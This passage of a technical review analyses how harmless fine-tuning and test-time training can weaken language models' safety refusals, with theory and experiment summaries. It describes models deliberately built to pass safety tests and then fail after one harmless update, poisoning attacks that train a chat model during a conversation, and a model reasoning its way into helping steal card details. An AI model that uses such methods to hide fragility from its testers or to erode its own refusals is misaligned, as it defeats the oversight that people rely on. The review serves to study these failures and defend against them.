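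The study is named after a behaviour in which a model reasons its way into complying with a harmful request. When asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this. Such reasoning appeared in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, so it explains only part of the drop in refusals. The models could still recognize harm, and answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time when the researchers asked them to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe.

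One of the models, s1.1-7B, was trained on only 1,000 science and puzzle problems with worked reasoning, and the researchers found none of the typical excuses in that data. Adding 50 examples of careful reasoning about harmful requests to the training set brought refusals back above 95% on the safety tests without reducing reasoning ability.

The ASRs in this study are not directly comparable with those above, because they count every answer the judge scored 2 or higher out of 5. An answer with a little harmful content would count here but not in the 2023 experiment. A stricter threshold would lower the ASRs, but the starting ASRs were below 5% at the same threshold, so most of the rise must be real.

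*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a kind of reasoning training in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. It finds that models trained this way on mathematics and programming kept their refusals on five safety benchmarks. Yet two of the model families that Yong and Bach tested had received only reinforcement learning and still lost their refusals, possibly because the 2025 paper analyses training with a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. Reinforcement learning on correct answers therefore does not protect refusals by itself, and the strength of any such penalty is worth checking before relying on it.

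### From fine-tuning data to test-time data

There is strong evidence that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, though the effect ranges from no change to the loss of most refusals. This evidence applies more to some test-time training designs than to others, because some make very small updates and others train for as long as the fine-tuning runs above.

| Training | Material | Gradient steps | What the loss covers |
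|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over Alpaca | About 52,000 instructions | About 400 | Answers |
| The eight-model comparison | 1,600 examples | 200 | Answers |
| The smallest fine-tuning runs | 100 examples | 25 | Answers |
| Clean-prompt update | One prompt | 1 to 10 | The prompt |
| Nearest-neighbour update | 50 retrieved texts | 50 or more | The retrieved text |
| ARC practice puzzles | Up to 250 puzzles | Up to a few hundred | Answers |
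| TTRL on competition problems | One set of problems | 250 | The model's own answers |

A clean-prompt update takes only one or two steps, so at similar learning rates it should do much less damage than any of the fine-tuning runs. With LoRA, which is common in test-time training, 100 examples did not raise the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the comparison across eight models, the median rise after 25 steps was 9 points, even among the runs that eventually did the most harm. The effect of one or two steps at those settings would probably be undetectable. This reasoning does not apply to practice puzzles or TTRL, which take as many steps as the runs that did serious damage.

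**Raw text.** A clean-prompt update trains only on the prompt, whereas in the fine-tuning experiments the loss covers the answer and treats the prompt as given:

fine-tuning loss = −log p(answer | prompt; θ)

Suppose the prompt is "Name a primary colour" and the answer is "Red". Fine-tuning raises the probability of "Red" at the start of the reply, which is also where a refusal would start. Thousands of such examples train the model to begin helping immediately. The clean-prompt update instead raises the probability of words in the prompt, such as "primary" after "Name a". This can still change how the reply starts, because the same weights predict both the prompt and the reply. But it should do less damage, because it does not directly train the model to comply.

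A long run of training on raw documents might weaken refusals by pulling the model back towards continuing whatever it reads, as it did in pretraining before it learned to refuse. None of the experiments in this section tests that, because they all train on questions with answers. They are better evidence about training on practice puzzles, which also have answers, than about training on a prompt or a retrieved document.

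Practice puzzles made from one task are narrow, so they resemble GSM8K more than Alpaca. The comparison across eight models suggests that most models would keep their refusals after training on them, though OLMo-2-13B shows that some might not. The form of the answers could weaken refusals further. Many test-time tasks have answers of a word or a letter, such as the true-or-false answers in the Boolean task from BIG-Bench Hard, and Guan and colleagues found that very short answers were among the more damaging kinds of harmless example. Training on step-by-step solutions would instead resemble reasoning training, where 1,000 examples were enough to remove most refusals.

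An ordinary user does not pick a prompt for its effect on the weights. The rates of 71% and higher scores after selected examples are therefore poor predictors of the effect of test-time training, and the results from random examples are better ones. But users often ask for lists or help with mathematics, which were over-represented among the damaging examples. An update on one prompt also has no other examples to dilute a damaging one, as a sample of 100 does.

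A developer who fine-tunes a model can test the result and discard a bad run, which is a valuable safeguard when runs with identical settings can give results 26 points apart. A test-time system normally answers with its new weights before anyone can test them.

In ordinary fine-tuning, the training data are unrelated to the harmful requests that come later. For example, a model might be trained on school mathematics and then asked about explosives. Test-time training usually removes this separation. A system that trains on retrieved text would look for passages similar to the question, so a question about explosives would retrieve passages about explosives, even if each passage were harmless chemistry or history. The model would then answer just after getting better at predicting text on that subject. This could weaken refusals more than training on unrelated data of the same length, but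 fine-tuning experiments on Alpaca or GSM8K cannot measure how much more.

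## Why a harmless gradient step can weaken refusals

The loss in a harmless update has no term for refusals, so a step can change refusals only by moving weights that also help produce them. The size of the change depends on the slope and curvature of the safety loss around the model's current weights.

### One step, to second order

Let the safety loss, L_safe, be the average of −log p(refusal) over a set of harmful requests, so that it is near 0 when the model refuses reliably. If the weights move by a small amount d, a Taylor expansion gives

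L_safe(θ + d) ≈ L_safe(θ) + g_safe · d + ½ dᵀHd

Here g_safe is the gradient of the safety loss, and the dot product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The matrix H holds the curvature, which is how fast the slope changes as the weights move. A harmless update moves the weights by d = −η g_task, where g_task is the gradient of its own loss. Substituting this gives the change in the safety loss after one step:

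change ≈ −η (g_task · g_safe) + ½ η² (g_taskᵀ H g_task)

The first term strengthens refusals if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, weakens them if they point in opposite directions, and is zero if they are perpendicular. The second term weakens refusals wherever the safety loss curves upwards along the task gradient, whichever way the safety gradient points.

As an example, take a model with two weights, u and v, both starting at 0, and the safety loss

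L_safe = 0.02 + 0.1u + 50v²

At the start, the loss is 0.02, so the model refuses with a probability of 98%. The safety gradient is (0.1, 0), a gentle slope along u. All the curvature is along v, where it equals 100. With a learning rate of 0.1, four different harmless updates have these effects:

| Task gradient (u, v) | First term | Second term | Change in safety loss | Chance of refusal afterwards |
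|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), same direction as the safety gradient | −0.01 | 0 | −0.01 | 99% |
| (−1, 0), opposite direction | +0.01 | 0 | +0.01 | 97% |
| (0, 1), perpendicular | 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 | 59% |
| (1, 1), partly the same direction | −0.01 | +0.50 | +0.49 | 60% |

The perpendicular gradient is fifty times as damaging as the opposing one because it moves the sharply curved weight. Even the last update, which is aligned with the safety gradient to first order, removes more than a third of the refusals. So removing the part of a task gradient that conflicts with safety, as gradient projection does, cannot by itself guarantee to preserve refusals.

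The learning rate determines which term matters more. Cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the damage from the opposing gradient tenfold, to 0.001, and the damage from the perpendicular gradient a hundredfold, to 0.005. Below a rate of 0.002, the opposing gradient does more damage.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, assume that safety training has reached a minimum of the safety loss. The safety gradient is then zero, so the first term disappears, and a small step can only raise the safety loss or leave it unchanged. They call this assumption idealized, and real models do not always fit it. For example, Gemma-3-12B complied with fewer harmful requests after training on medical exam questions.

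Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, prove that if the weights move by at most ε, the safety loss can rise by at most Lε, where L is the greatest local sensitivity of that loss. This limit holds for movement in every direction, so a small enough update is safe whatever data produced it. However, their experiments used a general instruction dataset in place of safety data, so the results do not show how large L is for refusals.

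### Why several steps can be worse than one

A model has billions of weights, so a step in a random direction should almost never disturb refusals. If 1,000 directions out of 8 billion matter for safety, a random step would have only about one eight-millionth of its squared length in those directions. This agrees with the Korean-language experiment described earlier, in which trained changes to the weights affected safety but random changes of the same size had no detectable effect.

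Springer and colleagues argue that training eventually moves the weights along the sensitive directions, even if the first step is perpendicular to them. Each step changes the point at which the next gradient is computed, and the curvature of the task loss can turn that gradient towards the sensitive directions.

We can see how by setting the safety slope along u in the example to zero and supposing that the task gradient at any point is (−1 + 0.1v, 0.1u). The gradient starts at (−1, 0), so the first step changes only u. That step raises u to 0.1, so the second gradient has a small component along v, which grows with every further step.

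| Steps at a learning rate of 0.1 | Movement along v | Rise in safety loss | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 98% |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 98% |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.10 | 89% |

Ten steps do about 2,000 times as much damage as two because the distance along v grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, and the safety loss grows with the square of that distance. Springer and colleagues prove that, early in training, the safety loss rises at least as fast as the fourth power of training time if a few directions contain nearly all the safety curvature, the first gradient is nearly perpendicular to those directions, and the task's curvature bends the path towards them.

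The third condition is the weak point. Measuring the bending took too much computation, so the researchers tested a simpler score for how far the finished update overlaps with the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights of two small models, the score was higher for most of the datasets that weakened safety more. But it did not identify the damaging Alpaca examples that He and colleagues' method selects, and it showed no clear relation to harmfulness when they trained with LoRA. The theorem also cannot show that any particular dataset must cause damage. Most models kept their refusals after 200 training steps on school mathematics, so the bending was probably weak or absent for those models on that dataset.

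Researchers also disagree about how sharply the safety loss curves. Guo and colleagues estimated its curvature from the gradients of refusals. Across most of the network, the estimate was roughly a hundred times lower after safety training than before. After they fine-tuned the model on 100 harmless examples, the estimate for the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions.

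They interpret the rise as the disruption that causes refusals to fail. But the rise could instead result from refusals becoming less likely, because their estimate depends on the probability of refusal, p. In the one-weight model from the first section, with refusal as the right token, the estimate would be (1 − p)², which is 0.0004 when p is 98% and 0.25 when p is 50%. So any update that made refusals less likely would raise the estimate, although this does not explain why the rise was confined to the last layers.

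### Refusals that depend on the first few words

The expansion describes how damage can arise from a step, but not what makes refusals so easy to disturb. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They call this shallow safety alignment. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

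p(harmful answer) = p(harmful opening) × p(harmful rest, given that opening)

Suppose safety training has cut the first factor to 1% but left the second at 90%, so the model gives a harmful answer 0.9% of the time. If an update then raises the first factor to 10%, the model gives a harmful answer 9% of the time, even though it has learned nothing new about the dangerous subject.

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues started the answers of the base Llama-2-7B, which had received no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot", and its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. On harmful answers, the token probabilities of the safety-trained and base models differed far more over the first few tokens than later. When Qi and colleagues started Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful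 answer, the model gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time.

The opening tokens also change fastest in fine-tuning. In fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the opening tokens had much larger gradients than later tokens, and six steps raised the ASR from 1.5% to 87.9%. Test-time training can take that many steps, but this experiment is weak evidence about harmless updates, because the examples directly taught the model to comply with harmful requests.

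Qi and colleagues provide more relevant evidence because they fine-tuned models on harmless data. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on summaries of everyday conversations raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 23.4%. With a penalty that mainly limited changes to the first five answer tokens, the ASR rose only to 3.2%, which is good evidence that much of the damage in that model came from changes to the opening tokens. In Gemma-1.1-7B, the same dataset raised the ASR by only 0.2 percentage points without any penalty, so habitually opening with a stock refusal does not by itself make a model fragile.

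Safety training is shallower in some models than in others. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, averaged over three models, a staged version of preference training suppressed harmful tokens at positions 20 to 100 of the answer 2.7 times as strongly as the ordinary version. A model may also detect harm well into an answer without refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn are inserted partway through a harmful answer, the model's internal state at those tokens clearly separates harmful from harmless content. So the shallow part may be the link from detecting harm to refusing, rather than the detection itself.

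Reasoning models are harder to fit into this account, because some of them reason their way into compliance many tokens after the opening.

### Refusals that depend on a few directions or weights

Other researchers locate the weakness inside the network. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. The refusal direction at a layer is the difference between two averages:

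r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

Adding r to the activations makes the model refuse more, and removing it makes it refuse less. If refusals depend on such a small part of the activations, an update that disturbs that part could weaken refusals while leaving most other abilities intact.

Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety behaviour, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reviews studies that traced safety behaviour to 50 attention heads, to 5% of neurons and even to a single neuron. These studies show that deliberately changing a few components is enough to break refusals, but not that a harmless gradient step will happen to make that change.

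*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) finds that the refusal direction drifted during ordinary instruction fine-tuning in three models, mostly early in training. The paper only speculates that this drift contributes to the loss of safety. The direction can also move without weakening refusals. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds that turning a base model into a chat model also changes the direction, though this training usually strengthens refusals.

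Refusal probably involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 groups of prompts that models refuse for different reasons. Removing the direction found from safety refusals nearly eliminated those refusals, but models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in groups such as incomplete or unsupported requests. Removing a direction computed from all 11 groups suppressed every kind of refusal. The different kinds therefore seem to have a large part in common and also parts of their own.

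A model's activations often still encode that a request is harmful after the model stops refusing it. Cao and colleagues found that a linear classifier could still detect harmfulness from the activations of models that had begun to comply with harmful requests. Guo and colleagues measured the signals for refusal and compliance across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew towards the output, but the compliance signal rose in earlier layers and ended higher.

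Copying the final layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weak evidence that the damage is in the late layers, because the final layer's activations almost completely determine the next token, and copying them would restore the refusal wherever the damage had occurred. The smaller effect of copying earlier layers' activations is better evidence.

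After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0%. Starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also lowered the ASR without any training, from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of the model. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the safety representations are intact. However, a refusal opening was just as effective in the base models that Qi and colleagues tested, which had no safety training. The recovery from an opening phrase could therefore come from surviving safety training or from an ordinary tendency to finish a refusal once it has begun.

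### Overwriting and general compliance

Perhaps the simplest explanation is that new learning overwrites old. The harmless task and the refusals use some of the same weights, and the task's gradient moves those weights in a direction that weakens refusals. This corresponds to the first term of the expansion, and it would explain why examples whose gradients resemble those of harmful examples are especially damaging.

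Conflict between gradients affects how bad the damage is, but strong conflict is not necessary for it. When Guo and colleagues trained on the Alpaca examples that He's method ranked as conflicting least with safety, these did less damage than random examples, but the model still complied with more than half of the harmful requests. A second ranking method, from Guan and colleagues, gave a less consistent result. In one version of the model with extra safety training, its least conflicting examples did slightly more damage than random ones.

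Harmless training might instead make a model more willing to do what it is asked. This would fit the contrast that Cao and colleagues found between general instructions and narrow tasks, because training on varied requests with helpful answers is close to training the model to comply. Wang and colleagues found that teaching a model to answer harmless requests it had wrongly refused can also make it more willing to answer harmful ones.

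The steering results in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also point to a shared threshold, because adding the refusal direction increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. But learning to comply cannot fully explain weakened refusals, because training on school mathematics problems, which also come with helpful answers, rarely weakened them. Compliance may generalize only when the training requests are varied.

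These explanations are compatible, because a general shift towards compliance could work by moving a few directions and could first show up in the opening words of an answer.

### How the training method shapes refusals

How a model was safety-trained may determine which explanation fits it. In September 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared three methods on the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trained the models to imitate good answers. The second added written reasoning about whether each request was safe. The third, ORPO, trained the models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

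Supervised fine-tuning, ORPO and reasoning training produced refusal directions that differed from each other and from those of the base models. The first two gave directions more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning training. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal direction was strongest in the middle-to-late layers after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, but its strength rose gradually through the network after reasoning training.

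The components that mattered most also varied with the training method and the model. In Llama, a single attention head had the largest effect after supervised fine-tuning, and it worked against refusal. After reasoning training, one block in the last layer dominated, while ORPO spread the effect over many blocks. In Gemma, both supervised fine-tuning and ORPO spread the effect widely. So results about one model's refusal circuit may not carry over to another model with the same architecture, let alone to one from a different family.

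ORPO gave the lowest attack success rates on a set of 420 harmful prompts. Llama's rate was 1.2% with ORPO, compared with 34.3% with supervised fine-tuning. But ORPO needs pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues used a different selection of prompts to train with it, which may account for part of the gap. Llama also refused 34.4% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones after ORPO training.

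No method achieved all three desired properties: refusals spread over many components, safety without a loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct. The experiments did not include fine-tuning the finished models on harmless data, so it remains unknown whether more widely spread refusals last longer under such training.

### What the explanations imply for raw text

The explanations lead to different expectations about updates on raw text, such as a clean prompt or a retrieved document.

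| Explanation | Expected effect of training on raw text | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals depend on the first few tokens | Small, because the loss does not cover the start of an answer | Probabilities change most at the start of the answer |
| Refusals depend on a few directions or weights | Usually tiny after one step, but large for some texts | Random changes of the same size do nothing, and effects vary widely between texts |
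| New learning overwrites shared weights | Weaker refusals after some texts and stronger refusals after others | At low learning rates, the effect is proportional to the rate |
| The model becomes more compliant in general | Small, because the text does not teach the model to help | Refusals of harmless requests fall as well |

If refusals depend on a few directions or weights, an update is more worrying when the model trains on a harmful request. Learning to predict a request for help building a bomb changes the weights that represent bombs and such requests, and the model's refusal may depend on the same weights.

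*Any-Depth Alignment* finds the clearest safety signal at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. An update on raw text may leave these tokens out of its loss, but it still changes the layers that process them. If the update pulled the model back towards its pretraining behaviour, the model might respond to a harmful request with broken output rather than compliance.

### Identical answers before the update, different answers after it

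*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, ICML 2026) proves that no test of the original model can rule out all these dangers if it examines only inputs and outputs. In terms of the expansion, such a black-box test measures the safety loss at the starting weights, but not its slope or curvature. Those depend on the weights themselves, and two models with very different weights can give identical answers.

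Consider a tiny model with two weights that multiplies its input by a × b. In model P, a and b are both 1. In model Q, a is 10 and b is 0.1. Both return every input unchanged, so no black-box test can tell them apart. Now train each for one step to return 1.1 for an input of 1, with a squared-error loss and a learning rate of 0.1:

| Model | Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
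|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.01 and 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Q | 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 10.001 and 0.2 | 2.00 |

P moves slightly towards the target, while Q moves far past it. The proof applies the same idea to matrices, replacing the last two layers, W₂W₁, with (W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁). The matrix A cancels out of every answer but changes the gradients. Bakman and colleagues show that someone can choose A so that one step on a given harmless batch produces any chosen output for a chosen forbidden input. They extend this to several forbidden outputs at once, up to one fewer than the width of the hidden layer.

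The formal theorem covers a narrower case than a whole language model:

- The part of the network that the step updates consists of two linear layers, and everything before them stays fixed.
- The update is one ordinary gradient step on a squared-error loss. Bakman and colleagues say that the construction extends to other smooth losses but do not prove it.
- The model makes some error on the harmless batch, so the gradient is not zero.
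- The sum of the batch's inputs, weighted by those errors, is not perpendicular to the forbidden input, and the first layer does not map the two onto the same line.

Under these conditions, every model that passes its tests has a fragile twin. The theorem gives no probability that ordinary training would produce one.

To show that language models can behave this way, Bakman and colleagues trained versions of two chat models to pass safety tests and then fail them after one harmless update. They updated these versions and the ordinary models with one gradient step on 32 harmless examples, using a learning rate of 0.0001. The table gives the percentage of answers to AdvBench requests that an automatic classifier rated safe.

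| Model | Before | After Alpaca | After Dolly | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary | 97.5 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, specially trained | 95.4 | 8.5 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 85.2 | 80.9 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral-7B, specially trained | 94.8 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 85.3 |

The specially trained models passed the test beforehand but failed it badly after a step on Alpaca, the dataset used to build them, or on Dolly, a similar dataset. A step on mathematics problems had much less effect. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that normal training produces such extreme fragility.

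The experiment's results for ordinary models are the more informative ones for harmless test-time updates. Llama's refusals did not weaken noticeably, even at ten times the learning rate. Mistral's share of safe answers fell by more than six percentage points after one step on Dolly or GSM8K, though a different set of 32 Alpaca examples left it almost unchanged at 85.1%. At ten times the learning rate, Mistral's output broke down. One harmless step can therefore modestly erode an ordinary model's safety training, at least with a batch of 32 examples. Testing the original weights would not have shown which of the two models was more vulnerable.

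## Updates on the prompt itself

The simplest form of test-time training uses the user's prompt as its only training text. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (2025) trains a LoRA adapter to lower the perplexity of incoming questions, which falls with the average next-token loss. This may also help the model predict the answers, because the same weights predict both. In four specialist fields, the perplexity of questions and that of their answers tended to rise and fall together.

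For a dangerous request, the answer could be a refusal or a harmful reply, and an update on the request might favour either.

### The clean-prompt experiment

In May 2026, Antonelli and colleagues tested seven open-weight chat models on the 50 AdvBench requests. For each request, they started from the original weights, took 1, 2, 5 or 10 gradient steps to make its words more probable, and sampled ten answers to it. The loss excluded the special tokens that mark the start and end of a turn. With LoRA, this came to 1,400 separate updates and 14,000 answers.

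They repeated the experiment on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, which takes some of its requests from AdvBench. The table gives ASR@10 with LoRA, in percent. The "highest after" columns show each model's highest result across the four step counts.

| Model | AdvBench, before | AdvBench, highest after | JailbreakBench, before | JailbreakBench, highest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 10 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
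| Llama3 8B | 2 | 22 | 0 | 24 |
| Llama3 70B | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 26 | 20 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 38 | 6 | 46 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 16 | 0 | 29 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 4.0 | 17.1 | 4.7 | 23.3 |

The same four models account for nearly all of the rise on both lists. Updating every weight instead of a LoRA adapter had similar results in the five models small enough to try it on, where the average on AdvBench rose from 4% to 20%.

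The harmful answers were concentrated on a minority of requests. After its most damaging update, Qwen2.5 7B gave 89 harmful answers out of 500, all from 19 of the 50 requests. If every request had carried the same risk, about 43 would have led to at least one harmful answer. The update left most refusals in place, but on those 19 requests the model gave a harmful answer almost half the time.

The two largest models seem resistant, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Antonelli and colleagues adapted the training settings from the smaller models instead of tuning them for these two, and they note that dedicated tuning might make the updates more damaging. Qwen3 32B also did worse on the 48 requests about drugs, explosives and other hazards. It gave harmful answers to 5 of them before any update, 12 after five steps and 12 after ten. Llama3 70B showed no increase on that set.

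### How firm the 17% is

The average of 17% takes the worst of four results for each model, but a provider has to choose a step count before it knows which one does the most harm. No single step count gave an average above 13%.

Picking the highest of four noisy results would raise the average even if the updates did nothing. If each model's true ASR@10 stayed at its starting value, and the number of affected requests varied between runs like independent random draws, the average of the highest results would be about 7%. Selection could therefore explain roughly 3 of the 13 points, though its real effect is probably smaller because a model's harmful answers tend to come from the same few requests each time.

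Gemma's fall from 10% to 8% is a difference of one request out of 50, and Llama3 70B's rise from 4% to 8% is a difference of two, so neither means much. Qwen2.5 7B went from 1 affected request to 19, and Llama3 8B from 1 to 11, increases too large to plausibly be due to chance.

The training settings are a bigger problem for applying the figure to a real service. Antonelli and colleagues reused learning rates and adapter settings they had chosen for a different experiment, which aimed to elicit harmful answers. A developer would choose settings that improve ordinary answers, and those could change the model less or more than the reused settings did.

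Antonelli and colleagues also ran the experiment through Tinker, the commercial fine-tuning service, on Qwen3 8B and on GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's open-weight model. Neither model gave any harmful answers out of 500 after five steps or after ten. This is close to the local result for Qwen3 8B, whose ASR@10 rose to 16% after one step but was only 2% after five or ten. They report that runs of fewer than five steps on Tinker were also unsuccessful, but the service did not let them set the adapter's scaling, so a single step there may have been a much smaller update.

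The result for GPT-OSS 120B is the only evidence in the study about a model of that size. Zero out of 50 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

### Broken answers that pass for harmful ones

Several update steps on one short text can damage a model's output. The safety judge wrongly classified all 50 broken answers mentioned earlier as unsafe. When Antonelli and colleagues added these to the 300 answers that people had labelled, the judge's accuracy fell from 91% to 78%.

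They then tried three ways of filtering out broken answers before counting harmful ones:

| Filter | Broken answers caught, out of 50 | Accuracy on all 350 answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 78.0% |
| Fixed rules for repetition, echoing and similar faults | 45 | 90.9% |
| A language model that judges coherence | 50 | 88.0% |
| The same, with instructions to accept answers cut off by a length limit | 50 | 92.3% |

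The fixed rules missed five neatly formatted answers that still had placeholders instead of content. The first language-model filter caught those five but wrongly discarded 20 genuine harmful answers, because every answer in the labelled collection is cut off at 150 tokens and the filter treated the cutoff as a fault.

The paper describes standard judges as overestimating ASR by up to 13 percentage points. That number is the drop in the judge's accuracy on a test set in which one answer in seven was broken. The size of the error depends on how many answers an update breaks, so the 13 points can't simply be subtracted from an ASR. Several of the published examples also open with "Sure, here is", a phrase the models had learned in other experiments. A clean-prompt update does not train the model to open that way, so a judge may misclassify its broken answers less often.

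Broken answers count as safe in all the ASRs from the clean-prompt experiment, so they cannot explain the rise, but they could explain some of the low figures. On the hazard set, the ASR@10 of Qwen3 8B rose from 19% before any update to 85% after one step, then fell to 0% after five. By then the model may have gone back to refusing, or it may have stopped writing coherent answers. Either would give an ASR of 0%.

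### Refusals of harmless requests

If a clean-prompt update makes a model more willing to answer anything, the model should also refuse fewer harmless requests. Antonelli and colleagues checked this on their 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench. They applied the same kind of update before each request and had a second judge decide whether the model refused.

| Model | Harmless requests refused before (%) | After, across the four step counts (%) |
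|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 13.1 | 9.4–12.7 |
| Llama3 8B | 30.0 | 10.2–33.0 |
| Llama3 70B | 11.6 | 8.3–10.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22.0 | 14.5–19.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.4 | 4.0–6.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.8 | 7.9–10.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 10.1 | 9.4–12.0 |

Antonelli and colleagues conclude from all their experiments together that an updated model "simply becomes more compliant overall". For clean-prompt updates, that fits Llama3 8B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Qwen3 8B, which gave more harmful answers and mostly refused fewer harmless requests. It does not fit Qwen2.5 7B, which had the largest rise in harmful answers but also refused more harmless requests at every step count, both with LoRA and when the update changed all the weights. That model became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which a general shift towards compliance would not cause.

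Part of the fall in refusals in the other models could be an artefact. The second judge assessed only whether an answer was a refusal, so it would count a broken answer as not refusing.

These runs are also the only ones in the experiment that used harmless training text. Llama3 8B's refusal rate fell from 30% to 10% after two steps, which suggests that a small update on harmless text can remove refusals. But the model had trained on the same requests it then answered, and it should not have refused them in the first place. The result does not show whether training on harmless text weakens refusals of harmful requests.

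### The gradient steps or the wording

Antonelli and colleagues trained on the harmful requests themselves, so the wording of those requests may have caused the rise from 4% to 17%. They instead take the rise as confirmation that test-time training weakens refusals whatever the training text.

A first-order approximation shows why wording could matter. Take one plain gradient step with learning rate η on a prompt x. For any answer y, the change in its log-probability is roughly

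log p(y | x; θ′) − log p(y | x; θ) ≈ η × ∇log p(x; θ) · ∇log p(y | x; θ)

The dot product is large when the weight changes that make the prompt more probable also make the answer more probable. A detailed harmful answer shares its subject and much of its vocabulary with the request, while a stock refusal shares little. Suppose, hypothetically, that the right-hand side is 1.5 for a harmful answer and 0.5 for a refusal. The odds of the harmful answer relative to the refusal then grow by a factor of e^(1.5 − 0.5), or about 2.7, so a 1% chance of a harmful answer becomes about 2.7%. An update on a cake recipe would favour neither answer much. If this account is right, the damage should be largely specific to the request used for the update.

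*Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, November 2026) comes closest to a test. It studies deliberate attacks on chat services that keep training during a conversation, but its control runs are directly relevant to harmless updates. Each of 100 conversations ended in a harmful request. After each of the eleven earlier messages, the system took one gradient step on a LoRA adapter, which it kept until the end. In the control runs, the model read and answered the same messages, but the adapter trained on other text. A separate group of runs had no updates.

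The table gives the ASR@10 on the final request, in percent, with the average calculated from the four models' results.

| Text the adapter trained on | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 69 | 20 | 19 | 43.8 |
| Harmless instructions from Alpaca | 67 | 58 | 21 | 28 | 43.5 |
| Harmless questions on the same subject | 64 | 66 | 30 | 14 | 43.5 |
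| Harmful messages on another subject | 72 | 74 | 26 | 21 | 48.3 |
| The conversation's own messages | 85 | 85 | 51 | 43 | 66.0 |

Eleven update steps on harmless text did not change the average. Eleven steps on the conversation's own messages, at the same learning rate, raised it by 22 points, so the small number of steps and the learning rate alone do not explain why the harmless updates had no effect. Harmful messages on another subject had at most a small effect. The increase came mainly from text that was both harmful and about the request that followed.

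The row for harmless questions on the same subject is useful for judging systems that train on retrieved passages, since those passages would usually be on the same subject as the request. The questions were about as long as the messages they replaced, and on average they did no more damage than unrelated instructions. Llama-3.1-8B is a possible exception, with a rise from 20% to 30%, and its single most likely answer was harmful in 23% of conversations instead of 15%. With 100 conversations, this could still be chance.

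In another comparison, Qwen3-8B was given only the final request, without the preceding conversation. The original model's most likely answer was harmful for 1% of requests, compared with 8% when the model used an adapter from the request's own conversation and 2.1% when it used adapters from the other conversations. In two further sets of conversations, whose earlier messages avoided explicit harmful requests, four updates produced no consistent rise.

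These controls are limited evidence about ordinary use. The conversations had weakened the models' refusals before any update, as the first row of the table shows, and a harmless update might have a different effect on a model that refuses reliably. Results for individual models moved by up to 11 points in either direction, so an average rise of about five points could have gone unnoticed. The adapters were also trained only on questions, not answers.

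Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the clean-prompt one. The user sent the same harmful request twelve times, and the adapter trained on it after each of the first eleven. Compared with identical conversations without updates, the ASR@10 rose from 4% to 26% for Llama-3.1-8B, but by no more than 2 points for the other three models. Those three included Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, although a single step on the request had affected both in the earlier study. The two designs are not equivalent, because a model that can see its own previous refusals may be more likely to refuse again. Still, the damage from training on a harmful request evidently depends on the model and the set-up.

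Together, the two studies support the claim that training on a harmful request can weaken some models' refusal of that request. This claim is narrower than the one Antonelli and colleagues make. There is no good evidence so far that a few steps of next-token prediction on harmless prompts weaken refusals in general.

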